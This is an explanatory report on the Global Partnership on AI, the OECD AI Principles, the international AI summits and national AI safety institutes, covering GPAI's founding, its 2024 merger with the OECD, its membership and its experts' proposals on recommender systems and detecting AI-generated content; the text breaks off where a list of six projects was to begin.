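# The Global Partnership on AI and national AI safety institutes

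## Coordination, testing and regulation: what the terms mean

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and the national AI safety institutes are two kinds of body through which governments work together on artificial intelligence without passing binding rules. Neither GPAI nor most of the institutes can give orders to companies. GPAI is a policy forum that governments launched in June 2020 and joined in July 2024 to the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries. According to the OECD, GPAI has had 46 members since February 2026. An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI. Britain founded one in November 2023, other governments followed, and an international network now connects them.

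The abbreviation GPAI can refer to the Global Partnership on AI, but in European Union law and the commentary around it, it usually stands for "general-purpose AI", meaning models that can do many different tasks. A "GPAI member" is therefore a country in the partnership, while the "GPAI code of practice" is a European document for companies that build such models and has no connection with the partnership. From here on, this report uses GPAI only for the partnership and writes the European term in full.

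### One model, three kinds of body

Agreeing on policy, producing technical evidence and imposing legal duties are all called "AI governance", but they are separate jobs. To see the difference, suppose a company has trained a new model and suspects that it could help an attacker break into computer networks. This is a common worry. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the EU identified cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

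A policy forum such as GPAI or the OECD can help governments agree that the problem exists and describe it in the same words. It can convene experts, organise shared research, collect what different countries have tried and draft principles about misuse. But it has no access to the model and no authority to make the company wait. Its output is soft law, meaning principles, declarations and codes that states or companies accept but no court or regulator can enforce.

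An AI safety institute can find out whether the suspicion is correct. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For the suspect model, staff might build a sealed-off copy of a company network, set the model to break in, and record how many steps it completes without human help. They might then take the public version, which should refuse such requests, and measure how much effort it takes to get round the refusal. The first test measures capability and the second measures safeguards, and a good result on one does not make up for a bad result on the other. If a model can hack well but refuses to, its safety depends on how well the refusal holds. Ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 made the same distinction. In the texts that the Australian government reproduces under the title *The Seoul Declaration by countries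 attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they wrote of measuring dangerous capabilities "in context and without appropriate mitigations", and they treated the strength of a model's safeguards as a separate criterion.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model by an outside body before release, while the developer can still fix what the testers find. It got its political backing at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models (UK government, 2023). China had joined the wider declaration but is not among the countries in that statement. In the version of the statement that includes the session's details, the governments also accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate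 frontier models built in their countries, "in accordance with their locally applicable legal frameworks". This qualification matters because a company can decline to hand over an unreleased model where no law requires it to.

If the tests find a problem, the institute can warn the developer, brief its own government and perhaps publish the results. It usually cannot stop the release. That requires binding regulation, which means legal duties backed by an authority that can demand information, order changes or impose penalties. A regulator with the necessary legal powers could require the developer to assess the hacking risk before release or to strengthen the safeguards. It could also fine the developer or keep the model off the market. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers of this sort over general-purpose AI models.

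The jobs support one another. To act against a dangerous model, a regulator needs evidence that the model is dangerous and a definition of what the law covers. One body can also do more than one job, as when a regulator runs its own tests. The cyberattack example shows which powers a body has when a company refuses.

Two of the terms are loosely defined. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. At Bletchley Park, governments described frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also included narrower systems with harmful capabilities. The threshold therefore changes whenever someone releases a better model. That is workable in a declaration, but companies need to know whether a law covers them. "AI safety institute" is also a broad term. Leaders at Seoul spoke of government-backed institutions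 that do research, testing "and/or" guidance, so a body that has never tested a model can qualify. The British and American bodies have both since dropped "safety" from their names, but they still fit this description.

### The OECD and its AI Principles

The OECD was founded in 1961 and is mainly a place where governments compare policies and agree on common standards. Most of its members are wealthy democracies. It has produced around 460 legal instruments, which vary in legal force. According to the notes in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Decision of its governing Council binds every member that does not abstain, while a Recommendation is not legally binding.

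For AI, governments chose a Recommendation. An expert group of more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities worked out its substance in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and the Council adopted the text on 22 May 2019. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments. Forty-two countries adopted it at the start (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019), and the OECD now counts 47 adherents.

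The first half of the Recommendation holds the five AI Principles:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- Those who build and run it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- They should be open about their systems, so that people know when they are dealing with AI and can challenge a result that harms them.
- AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives.
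- The people and organisations behind a system should answer for how it works.

The second half recommends that governments invest in research, support the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their rules, prepare workers and cooperate with one another. A revision in May 2024 extended the text to cover deliberate misuse, and added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

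The fourth principle is the relevant one for the model that might help hackers. Under it, a system should not pose "unreasonable" security risks, even under foreseeable misuse. Few governments or companies would object to that, partly because the Recommendation sets no test for what is unreasonable and does not name anyone to decide. The requirement about shutting systems down applies only "as appropriate". This wording lets countries with very different laws accept the same text, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

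Adhering to an OECD Recommendation is a political commitment open to both members and non-members. The OECD says adherents are expected to "do their best" to implement the principles, but an adherent that does little faces no penalty. Follow-up is collective, through an OECD committee that must report to the Council within five years of the Recommendation's revision, and at least every ten years after that, on how it is working.

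The committee's first such report, in 2024, found the Recommendation significant, useful and still relevant, but a committee reviewing its own standard was always likely to reach that verdict. The spread of the OECD's definition of an AI system is better evidence of influence. The OECD describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. According to the OECD, the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use this definition in laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance. Soft law acquires force when a legislature copies the definition into a statute, because courts can then apply it. But adherents can share a definition without acting alike, and we can infer little from it about whether they make their AI systems any safer.

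The principles gained wider support within weeks. The G20, a forum of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, none of them OECD members, met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June 2019. In their declaration, leaders of the G20 (2019) welcomed "the non-binding G20 AI Principles", which they had drawn from the OECD's Recommendation. Earlier that month, the G20's trade and digital ministers had annexed the principles to a statement in which they also called them non-binding. By welcoming the principles, a weaker commitment than adhering to them, China expressed support without becoming an adherent.

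### The AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have also met at a series of AI summits. Each has ended in a declaration, which is soft law.

- **Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023.** Twenty-eight countries, the United States and China among them, and the EU agreed that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic harm, and that they would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.
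- **Seoul, 21–22 May 2024.** Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and to develop a network for AI safety science, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement the next day.
- **Paris, 10–11 February 2025.** Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed a statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, on wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation.
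- **New Delhi, February 2026.** Ninety countries, the EU and a United Nations fund for agriculture endorsed a declaration, available from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), on seven themes ranging from skills and scientific research to energy-efficient AI.

The summits' titles and texts both reflect the change of emphasis. The titles went from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In Seoul, ministers said they planned to identify the level at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. The Paris statement contains no such thresholds and never uses the word "frontier". Its signatories dealt with safety in a short paragraph that praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The New Delhi declaration does not use the word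 "safety". Its nearest passage is about secure and trusted AI, and in it governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages.

The range of countries involved explains part of this. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), and many of the countries there have no frontier developer to supervise. Affordable access to AI is more urgent for them than testing unreleased models. A text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran can all endorse was also bound to require little of any of them.

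The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement in Paris. A British government spokesperson told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found it hard to see exactly what the government disagreed with in the text. The government denied that it was following the United States.

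The United States gave no official reasons, the Law Gazette reported. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, relays reports that American officials disliked the statement's stress on multilateralism and references to inclusivity and diversity. Britain, by contrast, wanted more substance on security and governance.

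Signing would have placed no legal duty on either country, so the consequences of refusing were political. The main international statement on AI that year lacked the signatures of the two governments that had gone furthest in building institutes to test frontier models. A year later, both joined a declaration in New Delhi that contained even less about safety.

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

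## How the Global Partnership on AI was founded and joined the OECD

GPAI is older than the AI summits. Canada and France originally planned a more independent body than today's GPAI, a panel of experts that would do for AI what an international scientific panel already did for climate change. They gave up part of that plan to bring in the United States, and GPAI lost more of its independence in 2024, when it merged with the OECD's AI work.

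### The plan for a climate-style panel

Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and French President Emmanuel Macron announced a joint statement on AI on 7 June 2018, shortly before a summit of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an international study group of government experts and specialists from science, industry and civil society. The two countries wrote that the group "must be able to work independently", with support from a small permanent structure.

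By December the study group was called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The Prime Minister of Canada published a draft mandate under which the panel would carry out analysis to "guide AI policy development" and write reports and assessments when its members asked for them. Its work would cover science and technology, the economy, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity.

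Simonite's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (2020) reported that the Global Partnership on AI was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body in which scientists assess climate research for governments. The United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence* argued for copying the IPCC on the grounds that it had given governments a common base of facts, that their work on climate policy eventually led to the Paris Agreement, and that AI, like climate change, was complex and uncertain.

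The comparison with the IPCC was limited from the start, because nearly every government belongs to the IPCC, while the AI panel was to grow out of the G7 and include countries that shared a list of values. Canada and France published that list in May 2019. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), participants would commit to ten values, including human rights, transparency, democratic institutions and narrower digital divides. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the EU were listed as interested, but the United States was not.

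Independence was also a concern. The *Nature* editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) called on governments to support the panel and shield it from undue influence. This was a reasonable request because governments would choose many of the experts and pay the staff, and GPAI's later history supports it.

### How the United States came to join

Canada and France had planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019. According to *A new institution for governing AI*, a 2024 commentary from the Brookings think tank, every G7 member except the United States supported the plan. The formal launch took place ten months later than planned.

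The Trump administration argued that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation. White House officials feared damage to US technology firms, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020), even though the group could not regulate companies and its recommendations would not be binding. Their suspicion had some basis, since Brookings reports that Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the market-led American approach.

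The United States reversed its position in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, gave the Associated Press two reasons in a report published by Inquirer Technology as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). First, he said Chinese companies were trying to shape United Nations standards on facial recognition and surveillance, and that democracies needed shared principles to counter them. The French digital minister, Cédric O, had already warned the Americans that staying out would help China. Second, the group had changed. Kratsios said American negotiators had pushed to establish that the group would neither set standards nor make policy.

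It is hard to tell how much each reason counted, but the change of scope is easier to trace because it later appeared in the partnership's own rules. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the partnership worked on applying AI and putting agreed principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and stayed out of national defence. The 2018 mandate to guide policy development had narrowed to guiding the "responsible adoption" of AI.

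The name also changed. Brookings attributes this to American membership, saying the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. The dates don't quite fit, since Simonite reported the new name in January 2020, when the United States was still the only G7 country that hadn't joined. If Brookings is right about the motive, the other governments probably dropped the word "panel" to persuade the United States to join. The United States also supported placing the secretariat at the OECD and suggested basing the partnership on the OECD AI Principles, which it had already accepted.

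G7 technology ministers agreed to go ahead with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) on 28 May 2020, and some press reports treat that as the launch. The full group of founders launched it on 15 June. GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The usual figure of 15 founding members includes the EU as well as 14 countries.

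The founders set up working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They asked the experts to look at COVID-19 first. The same day, the OECD (2020) announced that it would host the secretariat, though it still had to finalise the terms.

### The first structure and its problems

GPAI initially divided power between governments and experts. A Council of ministers or their deputies from every member had the final say, and a Steering Committee below it turned its direction into work plans. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the committee had five government representatives and six others. The 2022 rules changed this to six of each.

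The committee voted only when somebody objected, and a decision then needed a two-thirds majority. With all twelve seats filled, that meant eight votes, so neither the governments nor the experts could win without at least two votes from the other group. This gave the experts more formal power than outsiders usually have in an intergovernmental body, although the Council could still overrule them on anything important.

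The experts numbered between 100 and 150 in 2021. Governments nominated most of them, but they served as individuals and did not represent their countries. They worked unpaid, for about six to eight hours a month. Their working groups proposed projects, carried out the ones that members approved, and published the results under their own names with a disclaimer.

Separate offices supported the governments and the experts. The secretariat at the OECD in Paris organised government meetings, handled applications and managed its own budget, but under the Terms of Reference it had no role in the substance of the experts' work. Two centres of expertise supported that work, one in Montreal for the groups on responsible AI and data governance and one in Paris for the other two groups. Japan later added a third centre in Tokyo.

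The centres' formal role was to provide administrative help, but according to Brookings, Canada and France in effect organised all the substantive work, and other members felt that the partnership did not belong to them. Institutes elsewhere, and even the OECD, had no clear way to contribute.

The Global Partnership on AI also had funding problems. To attract members, the founders had let them expect contributions to be small, in kind or voluntary. By November 2022 the rules required members to fund the secretariat in equal shares, though these payments were still called "voluntary contributions". The research centres were funded separately. A government can pay an international organisation fairly easily but can hardly pay another government's research centre, so a member that wanted to support a project in Montreal had trouble doing so. Brookings blames the uncertain finances for frequent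 staff turnover and a loss of early momentum.

By 2024 each member's annual contribution to the secretariat was EUR 54,000, or a little under EUR 1.6 million in total if all 29 members at the time paid. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. The comparison is rough because the centres had their own budgets in addition to the secretariat's, but GPAI had no such guarantee and no single budget.

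Brookings thought the deepest problem was that people had joined GPAI for different purposes. Many experts expected to recommend policy and take part in international policymaking. The United States and some large European countries insisted that policy was the job of officials in places like the OECD and the European Commission, and wanted GPAI to produce practical tools. The rules allowed both readings because they excluded "norms or policy" but let working groups make "practical recommendations" and ministers issue recommendations of their own. Brookings reports that experts were frustrated and that GPAI produced few useful outputs. Meanwhile, the OECD's own network of AI experts was producing definitions and classification schemes that governments could use, and it attracted experts who wanted their work to have an effect.

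Brookings clearly prefers the OECD's way of working, and it made its judgment after the merger. But its diagnosis of the problems with money and duplication matches GPAI's internal papers.

### The 2024 merger

The merger began when the agreement between Canada, France and the OECD under which the OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat was due to expire in December 2023. Members spent that year trying to negotiate a replacement but failed, according to GPAI's concept note on the partnership's future (2024). They got a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024. Also in December 2023, ministers of the GPAI countries declared their dedication to strengthening the partnership's "independent and unique identity".

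A working group, initially of 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024 and proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could keep its name and merge with the OECD's AI work. On 7 March officials from the member governments chose the merger. Leaving the OECD would have required finding a new host in less than four months, and the note identifies no candidate. The final draft went to ministers on 26 June, and those who did not object within two days were counted as consenting.

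Trudeau and Macron also discussed GPAI privately at the G7 summit in Italy that June, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024).

Judging from the concept note, the most obvious problem officials wanted to fix was duplication. The OECD was running one secretariat for its own AI work and another for GPAI, and each side had its own experts. GPAI's data governance group overlapped with the OECD's group on data and privacy, and its responsible AI group overlapped with the OECD's group on risk and accountability. The merger combined the experts into one community with a single secretariat.

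The new arrangement also made funding steadier. The OECD's core budget, to which all OECD countries contribute, now pays for most of the secretariat. Members from outside the OECD pay EUR 20,000 a year, 63% less than before. Eight such countries now belong, so their dues total about EUR 160,000, a small part of what GPAI's old secretariat cost. The merged partnership depends on the OECD's wealthier members for nearly all its other funding.

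Membership was the most delicate of the three issues because six GPAI countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) did not belong to the OECD and could have ended up with a lower status than the others. The concept note therefore promised all members "equal footing", with no distinctions between them in any part of the partnership's operation. This includes votes on the work programme and on new members, and the OECD was arranging for citizens of all member countries to be eligible for jobs in the secretariat. The equality is limited, however, because GPAI's budget becomes part of the OECD's overall budget after GPAI's members approve it, and the OECD's procedures apply throughout.

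Ministers announced GPAI's merger with the OECD in New Delhi on 3 July 2024. In the summit declaration, GPAI (2024) called the merger "a renewed vision" and invited other countries to join. GPAI stopped updating its own website immediately afterwards. Science|Business described the merged GPAI as "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which countries outside the OECD have a say. The three expert centres continued to operate, still funded by their own governments.

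Officials had spent months writing about an "integrated partnership". Ministers meeting in Belgrade that December confirmed that the official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" (GPAI, 2024).

### Who decides and who observes

The concept note and the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* describe three governing bodies and an expert community.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does | Power to decide |
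|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers from all members, with senior people from business, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and the expert centres | Gives general direction, endorses the Plenary's decisions, adopts declarations | Members only |
| Plenary | Officials from all members, with observers | Approves the work programme, budget, publications and new members | Members only, by consensus |
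| Steering Group | Some member governments, the EU, outside groups, the expert centres and co-chairs of the expert groups | Prepares proposals between Plenary meetings | None |
| Expert community | More than 500 specialists in working groups | Advises, researches and helps to write reports | None |

The Plenary makes most of the substantive decisions, meeting twice a year and deciding in writing between meetings when needed. Its observers include businesses, civil society groups, trade unions, the technical community, the three centres and the co-chairs of the expert groups. They can speak but do not take part in decisions. Other countries and international organisations may observe if all members agree.

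A report goes through these bodies in the following order:

1. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on it.
3. The Plenary comments on the revised outline.
4. The secretariat writes the full report in consultation with the experts.
5. The Plenary approves the report and clears it for release.
6. The secretariat publishes it with the GPAI and OECD logos.

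The Plenary works by consensus, so a single government can hold up a report at the fifth step. Under the old rules, the experts who led a project had to approve its results and published them on their own responsibility. Experts can still do projects outside the official programme, but these carry a separate "affiliated" brand and get no money from GPAI's budget. Members have three weeks to comment on each proposal.

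The experts also lost their votes on the Steering Committee, because the body that replaced it makes no decisions. In return, they moved closer to policymaking. Brookings expects GPAI's work to feed directly into the OECD's recommendations, which was not possible under the old partnership. A report that every member government has approved may well carry more weight with those governments, but it is also less likely to criticise any of them, because an assessment that embarrassed a large member would need that member's consent. This is quite different from the study group that Canada and France described in 2018.

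OECD and non-OECD countries seem to have equal standing in GPAI's leadership. India and Slovakia shared the chair in late 2024, Serbia and Slovakia in 2025, and Singapore and South Korea at the Council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to the summary from GPAI (2026). Each pair included one OECD country and one non-OECD country. The chairs organise the agenda but have no more power than other members to settle a disagreement.

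### How a country joins

A country that wants to join must meet three conditions and go on meeting them:

- It must adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI.
- It must show that it plays an active part in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad.
- It must show that it can nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute.

A country must also commit to paying the EUR 20,000 in annual dues. To apply, it first emails the secretariat. If the initial review is favourable, the country fills in an application form, which goes to all members, and may attend some meetings while they consider the application. Once the members agree by consensus, the country becomes a member by exchanging letters with the OECD.

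The conditions are close to the ones GPAI used before the merger, though a country must now adhere to the Recommendation itself, where before it could endorse a copy of the principles in GPAI's own rules. The bigger change is that one objection is now enough to keep a country out. Admission used to need two-thirds of the members, so in a full vote of 29, ten would have had to object. The earlier rules also let two-thirds of the members expel a country that had broken its commitments. The concept note contains no such procedure, and if consensus applied to expulsions too, a country could presumably block its own expulsion.

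The OECD does not publish a threshold for any of the three conditions, such as a minimum human rights record or number of experts, so in practice a country qualifies when all the existing members agree to admit it.

### Who belongs and who is absent

The partnership grew from its 15 founders to 25 members in late 2021 and 29 after the November 2022 summit. Brookings calls this near-doubling GPAI's most demonstrable success, and impressive given the state of international relations. The merger then raised membership to 44 countries plus the EU. This increase is less of an achievement than it looks, because every country the merger added was an OECD member that joined without applying. The six members from outside the OECD had all belonged to GPAI already.

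Malta and Saudi Arabia, the only countries admitted since the merger, joined in February 2026, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the EU. The OECD still listed 46 countries in September 2026. In 2024 ministers had promised "a particular focus on low and middle-income countries", and Audrey Plonk, an OECD deputy director, had told Science|Business that Africa was a focus. But both new members are rich countries, and Senegal remains the only African member. Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates are not GPAI members, but they take part in the Friends of the Hiroshima Process, a looser group that supports a G7 code of conduct for AI developers.

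Dues of EUR 20,000 are unlikely to explain this. Adhering to the Recommendation, documenting a record on responsible AI and supplying experts all take staff time, which a small ministry may prefer to use for other work. The benefits of joining are also modest, since the OECD publishes most of its AI work for anyone to read.

China is the most important country outside the partnership. Science|Business noted in 2024 that the original project had only weak support from the United States and little involvement by China, the two main sources of AI technology. Officials did not comment when its reporter raised the possibility of China joining the merged partnership.

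The founders committed themselves to "shared democratic values" as set out in the OECD Recommendation, to which China has not adhered. This is the obvious explanation for China's absence, but the wording alone can't be an insurmountable obstacle, because China endorsed the G20's version of the principles and signed the Bletchley Declaration.

Saudi Arabia's admission weakens the explanation further, because it shows that the membership test does not by itself keep out undemocratic governments. The country is an absolute monarchy, and every GPAI member agreed to admit it to a partnership that began with a commitment to democratic values. According to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026), Saudi officials pointed out that their country had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI database, the third-largest contribution in the world. Those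 submissions are evidence of activity and perhaps of expertise, but they are little evidence of respect for human rights, which is explicitly part of the second condition.

Politics explains China's absence better. The United States joined partly to counter China. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) reports that Kratsios called GPAI an "important" check on the Chinese approach to AI. Brookings describes one American aim as a coalition that would isolate China. Since 2024, any member, including the United States, has been able to veto a Chinese application. The Chinese government would therefore have little reason to apply to a body that others built partly to counter it.

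China has instead built its own organisation. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), they included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The organisation is too new to judge by results, and signing is little indication of how active a member will be. But ten African governments signed, while GPAI has admitted none since the merger. Two GPAI members, Brazil and Serbia, also signed, and Serbia had co-chaired the partnership the year before.

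## What the Global Partnership on AI has produced

Before the merger, GPAI mostly produced expert reports, along with declarations by its ministers. Since then, its programme has also included work on the OECD's databases and tools. GPAI can't make anyone act on its work, so it makes sense to judge that work by whether it changed what a government, company or legislature did. Two projects on responsible AI are easier to judge than most because each ended in a specific request, one to social media companies and the other to lawmakers.

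### From proposal to report

GPAI began with four working groups. The responsible AI group dealt with how people should build, use and govern AI, and the data governance group dealt with how organisations collect, share and protect data. A third group studied AI in the workplace, and the fourth studied how businesses adopt AI. In 2021 the responsible AI group had one committee on climate change and another on the governance and transparency of social media (GPAI, 2021).

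After member governments approved a proposal, two experts usually led the project and brought in outside specialists, while one of the research centres supplied staff. The working group then decided whether to release the report. Eight GPAI experts and eight invited specialists wrote a 2023 report on detecting AI-generated content. One of them, Raja Chatila, also co-chaired the working group that approved its release, so the group's review was not independent.

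The Global Partnership on AI's experts published under their own names, and publication did not mean government approval. This let them propose things that many member governments would have refused to sign, but it also made the proposals easy for those governments to ignore.

### Do social media feeds lead people towards extremism?

A recommender system is the software that chooses which posts each social media user sees, and in what order. It learns from what the user clicks on, likes or shares. But users can only respond to what the system has already shown them, so it partly learns from its own earlier choices. In *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) worried that this loop could lead people towards harmful content, especially since users already lean towards posts that express outrage or attack political opponents.

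The paper reviewed existing studies, some of which reported significant harm while others reported small effects or none. It attributes much of this disagreement to method. Outside researchers can record what volunteers see, analyse data that companies release, or run automated accounts that follow the recommendations. But they can't change the algorithm, so they can't tell whether it pushed someone towards extremist videos or whether that person would have found them anyway.

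Social media companies can measure how their algorithms affect users by giving different groups different versions and comparing the results. They do this routinely, usually to see which version keeps people more engaged. If a company assigns users at random and the groups are large enough, it can attribute a clear difference between the groups to the algorithm.

The paper proposed that governments work with companies on the same kind of experiment, but measure users' engagement with terrorist and violent extremist content and their movement towards it. Companies would report the effects without handing over their code or users' personal data. New Zealand was the test case, and its government invited one company to take part.

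This was a better design than the outside studies, but it depended on a company agreeing to look for harm caused by its own product. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) described a year of talks with Twitter, other companies and governments. Some took place through the Christchurch Call, an initiative by governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. At its 2022 summit, the United States and New Zealand announced a pilot with Twitter and Microsoft. Another organisation, OpenMined, would provide software for studying company data while protecting users' privacy.

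This work had some effect on policy, since two governments and two large companies had agreed to try the kind of study GPAI's experts wanted. But there were no results when the report came out in November 2022, and Elon Musk's acquisition of Twitter had become public just as the report went to press. The report criticized companies for sending mostly legal and policy staff to discuss engineering questions. It also said GPAI's experts needed to learn more about how governments work, and suggested that an independent regulator could coordinate future pilots.

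The project's link to EU law is weaker. *Governance and Human Rights*, by the Montreal centre CEIMIA, described plans to work with EU bodies on implementing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission had proposed that law in December 2020, almost a year before the first GPAI report, and the draft already gave approved researchers access to platforms' data. Article 40 of the final law gives them access to the largest platforms' data, but does not let them require a platform to run the experiments that GPAI's experts considered necessary.

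### A detector for every new model

The second request was for a new legal rule. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argued in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* that before releasing a new foundation model, a company should have to demonstrate a reliable way to detect the model's output. Foundation models are general models trained on large amounts of data, such as those behind ChatGPT. The detector would be free for the public to use, so a teacher could paste in an essay and find out whether the model had written any of it.

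The authors left the choice of method to the developer and described several:

- **Watermarking.** The model's word choices contain a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can look for.
- **Statistical detection.** A classifier looks for features that distinguish the model's writing from human writing, without a deliberate watermark.
- **Logging.** The company stores everything its model writes and compares a submitted text with the log, much as a plagiarism checker would.

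The paper argues that logging would cope best with people who reword a text to avoid detection. But a log only covers text that passes through the company's own systems, so it would miss the output of a model that people download and run on their own computers.

The paper cites GPT-2 as a precedent. OpenAI released this language model in stages between February and November 2019 while it and outside partners studied the risks. Detectors were about 95% accurate on texts of around 200 words, but accuracy fell as low as 74% when someone had adapted the model to a particular subject. Even at 95% accuracy, a school checking 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves would wrongly flag about 50, if the errors fell equally on human and machine writing. GPT-2 was also much less fluent than the models the rule was meant for. The precedent shows that a developer can study detection before release,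 but it is weak evidence that detection would be reliable enough to serve as a legal condition for release.

The EU's AI Act now has a similar requirement, but it differs from the experts' proposal in several ways, so GPAI may not deserve credit for it. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format and make it detectable. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market.

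| | The experts' proposal | Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of new state-of-the-art foundation models | Providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text |
| Standard | Detection "with a high degree of reliability" | Effective and reliable methods, as far as technically feasible |
| Before release | The developer demonstrates a working detector | The provider must comply, but need not demonstrate a detector |
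| Public access | A free tool for everyone | No requirement for a free public tool |
| If the developer fails | It may not release the model | Fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The biggest practical difference between the proposal and the Act is the standard of reliability. Under the proposal, a company that could not build a reliable detector could not release its model. The Act, as quoted by Conventus Law, requires methods that are robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", so a provider can comply with an imperfect method if nothing better is practical. The Act also covers many more systems than the proposal did, though the Commission's guidelines exempt source code and some industrial uses.

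The experts could have had some influence on the Act, because they published in July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating it. But others had already proposed the idea. Knott and colleagues cited an open letter calling for watermarking from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, and earlier proposals that people should have a right to know when content comes from a machine. The two most distinctive parts of their plan, proof before release and a free public detector, are not in Article 50(2). The text of the law is therefore not evidence that the EU adopted GPAI's proposal, though the experts may have added to the pressure for such a rule.

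The proposal has received some attention in research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment prepared for governments, cites the journal version. But Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the assessment, co-wrote the proposal, so the citation is only weak evidence that it reached new readers.

### Declarations and projects since the merger

In the Belgrade declaration of 4 December 2024, ministers from GPAI countries committed to further analysis of many subjects, including employment, intellectual property, biotechnology, agriculture and the environment, but set no deadlines or targets. The declaration suggests how general a text may have to be for all the member governments to agree on it.

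Members still had trouble agreeing on the text. According to the meeting record from GPAI (2025), someone suggested a reference to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is also non-binding, but the chair left it out because members were not "fully aligned". One delegation submitted a note on how it understood the word "gender", and one needed more time for its internal approvals. EU governments approved the declaration on 19 December, in a procedure that the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) lists under "non-binding instruments". The Government of Serbia later announced that all 44 countries and the EU had formally adopted the declaration.

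The Council's meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 produced a more practical programme. In the co-chairs' summary, GPAI listed six main projects:

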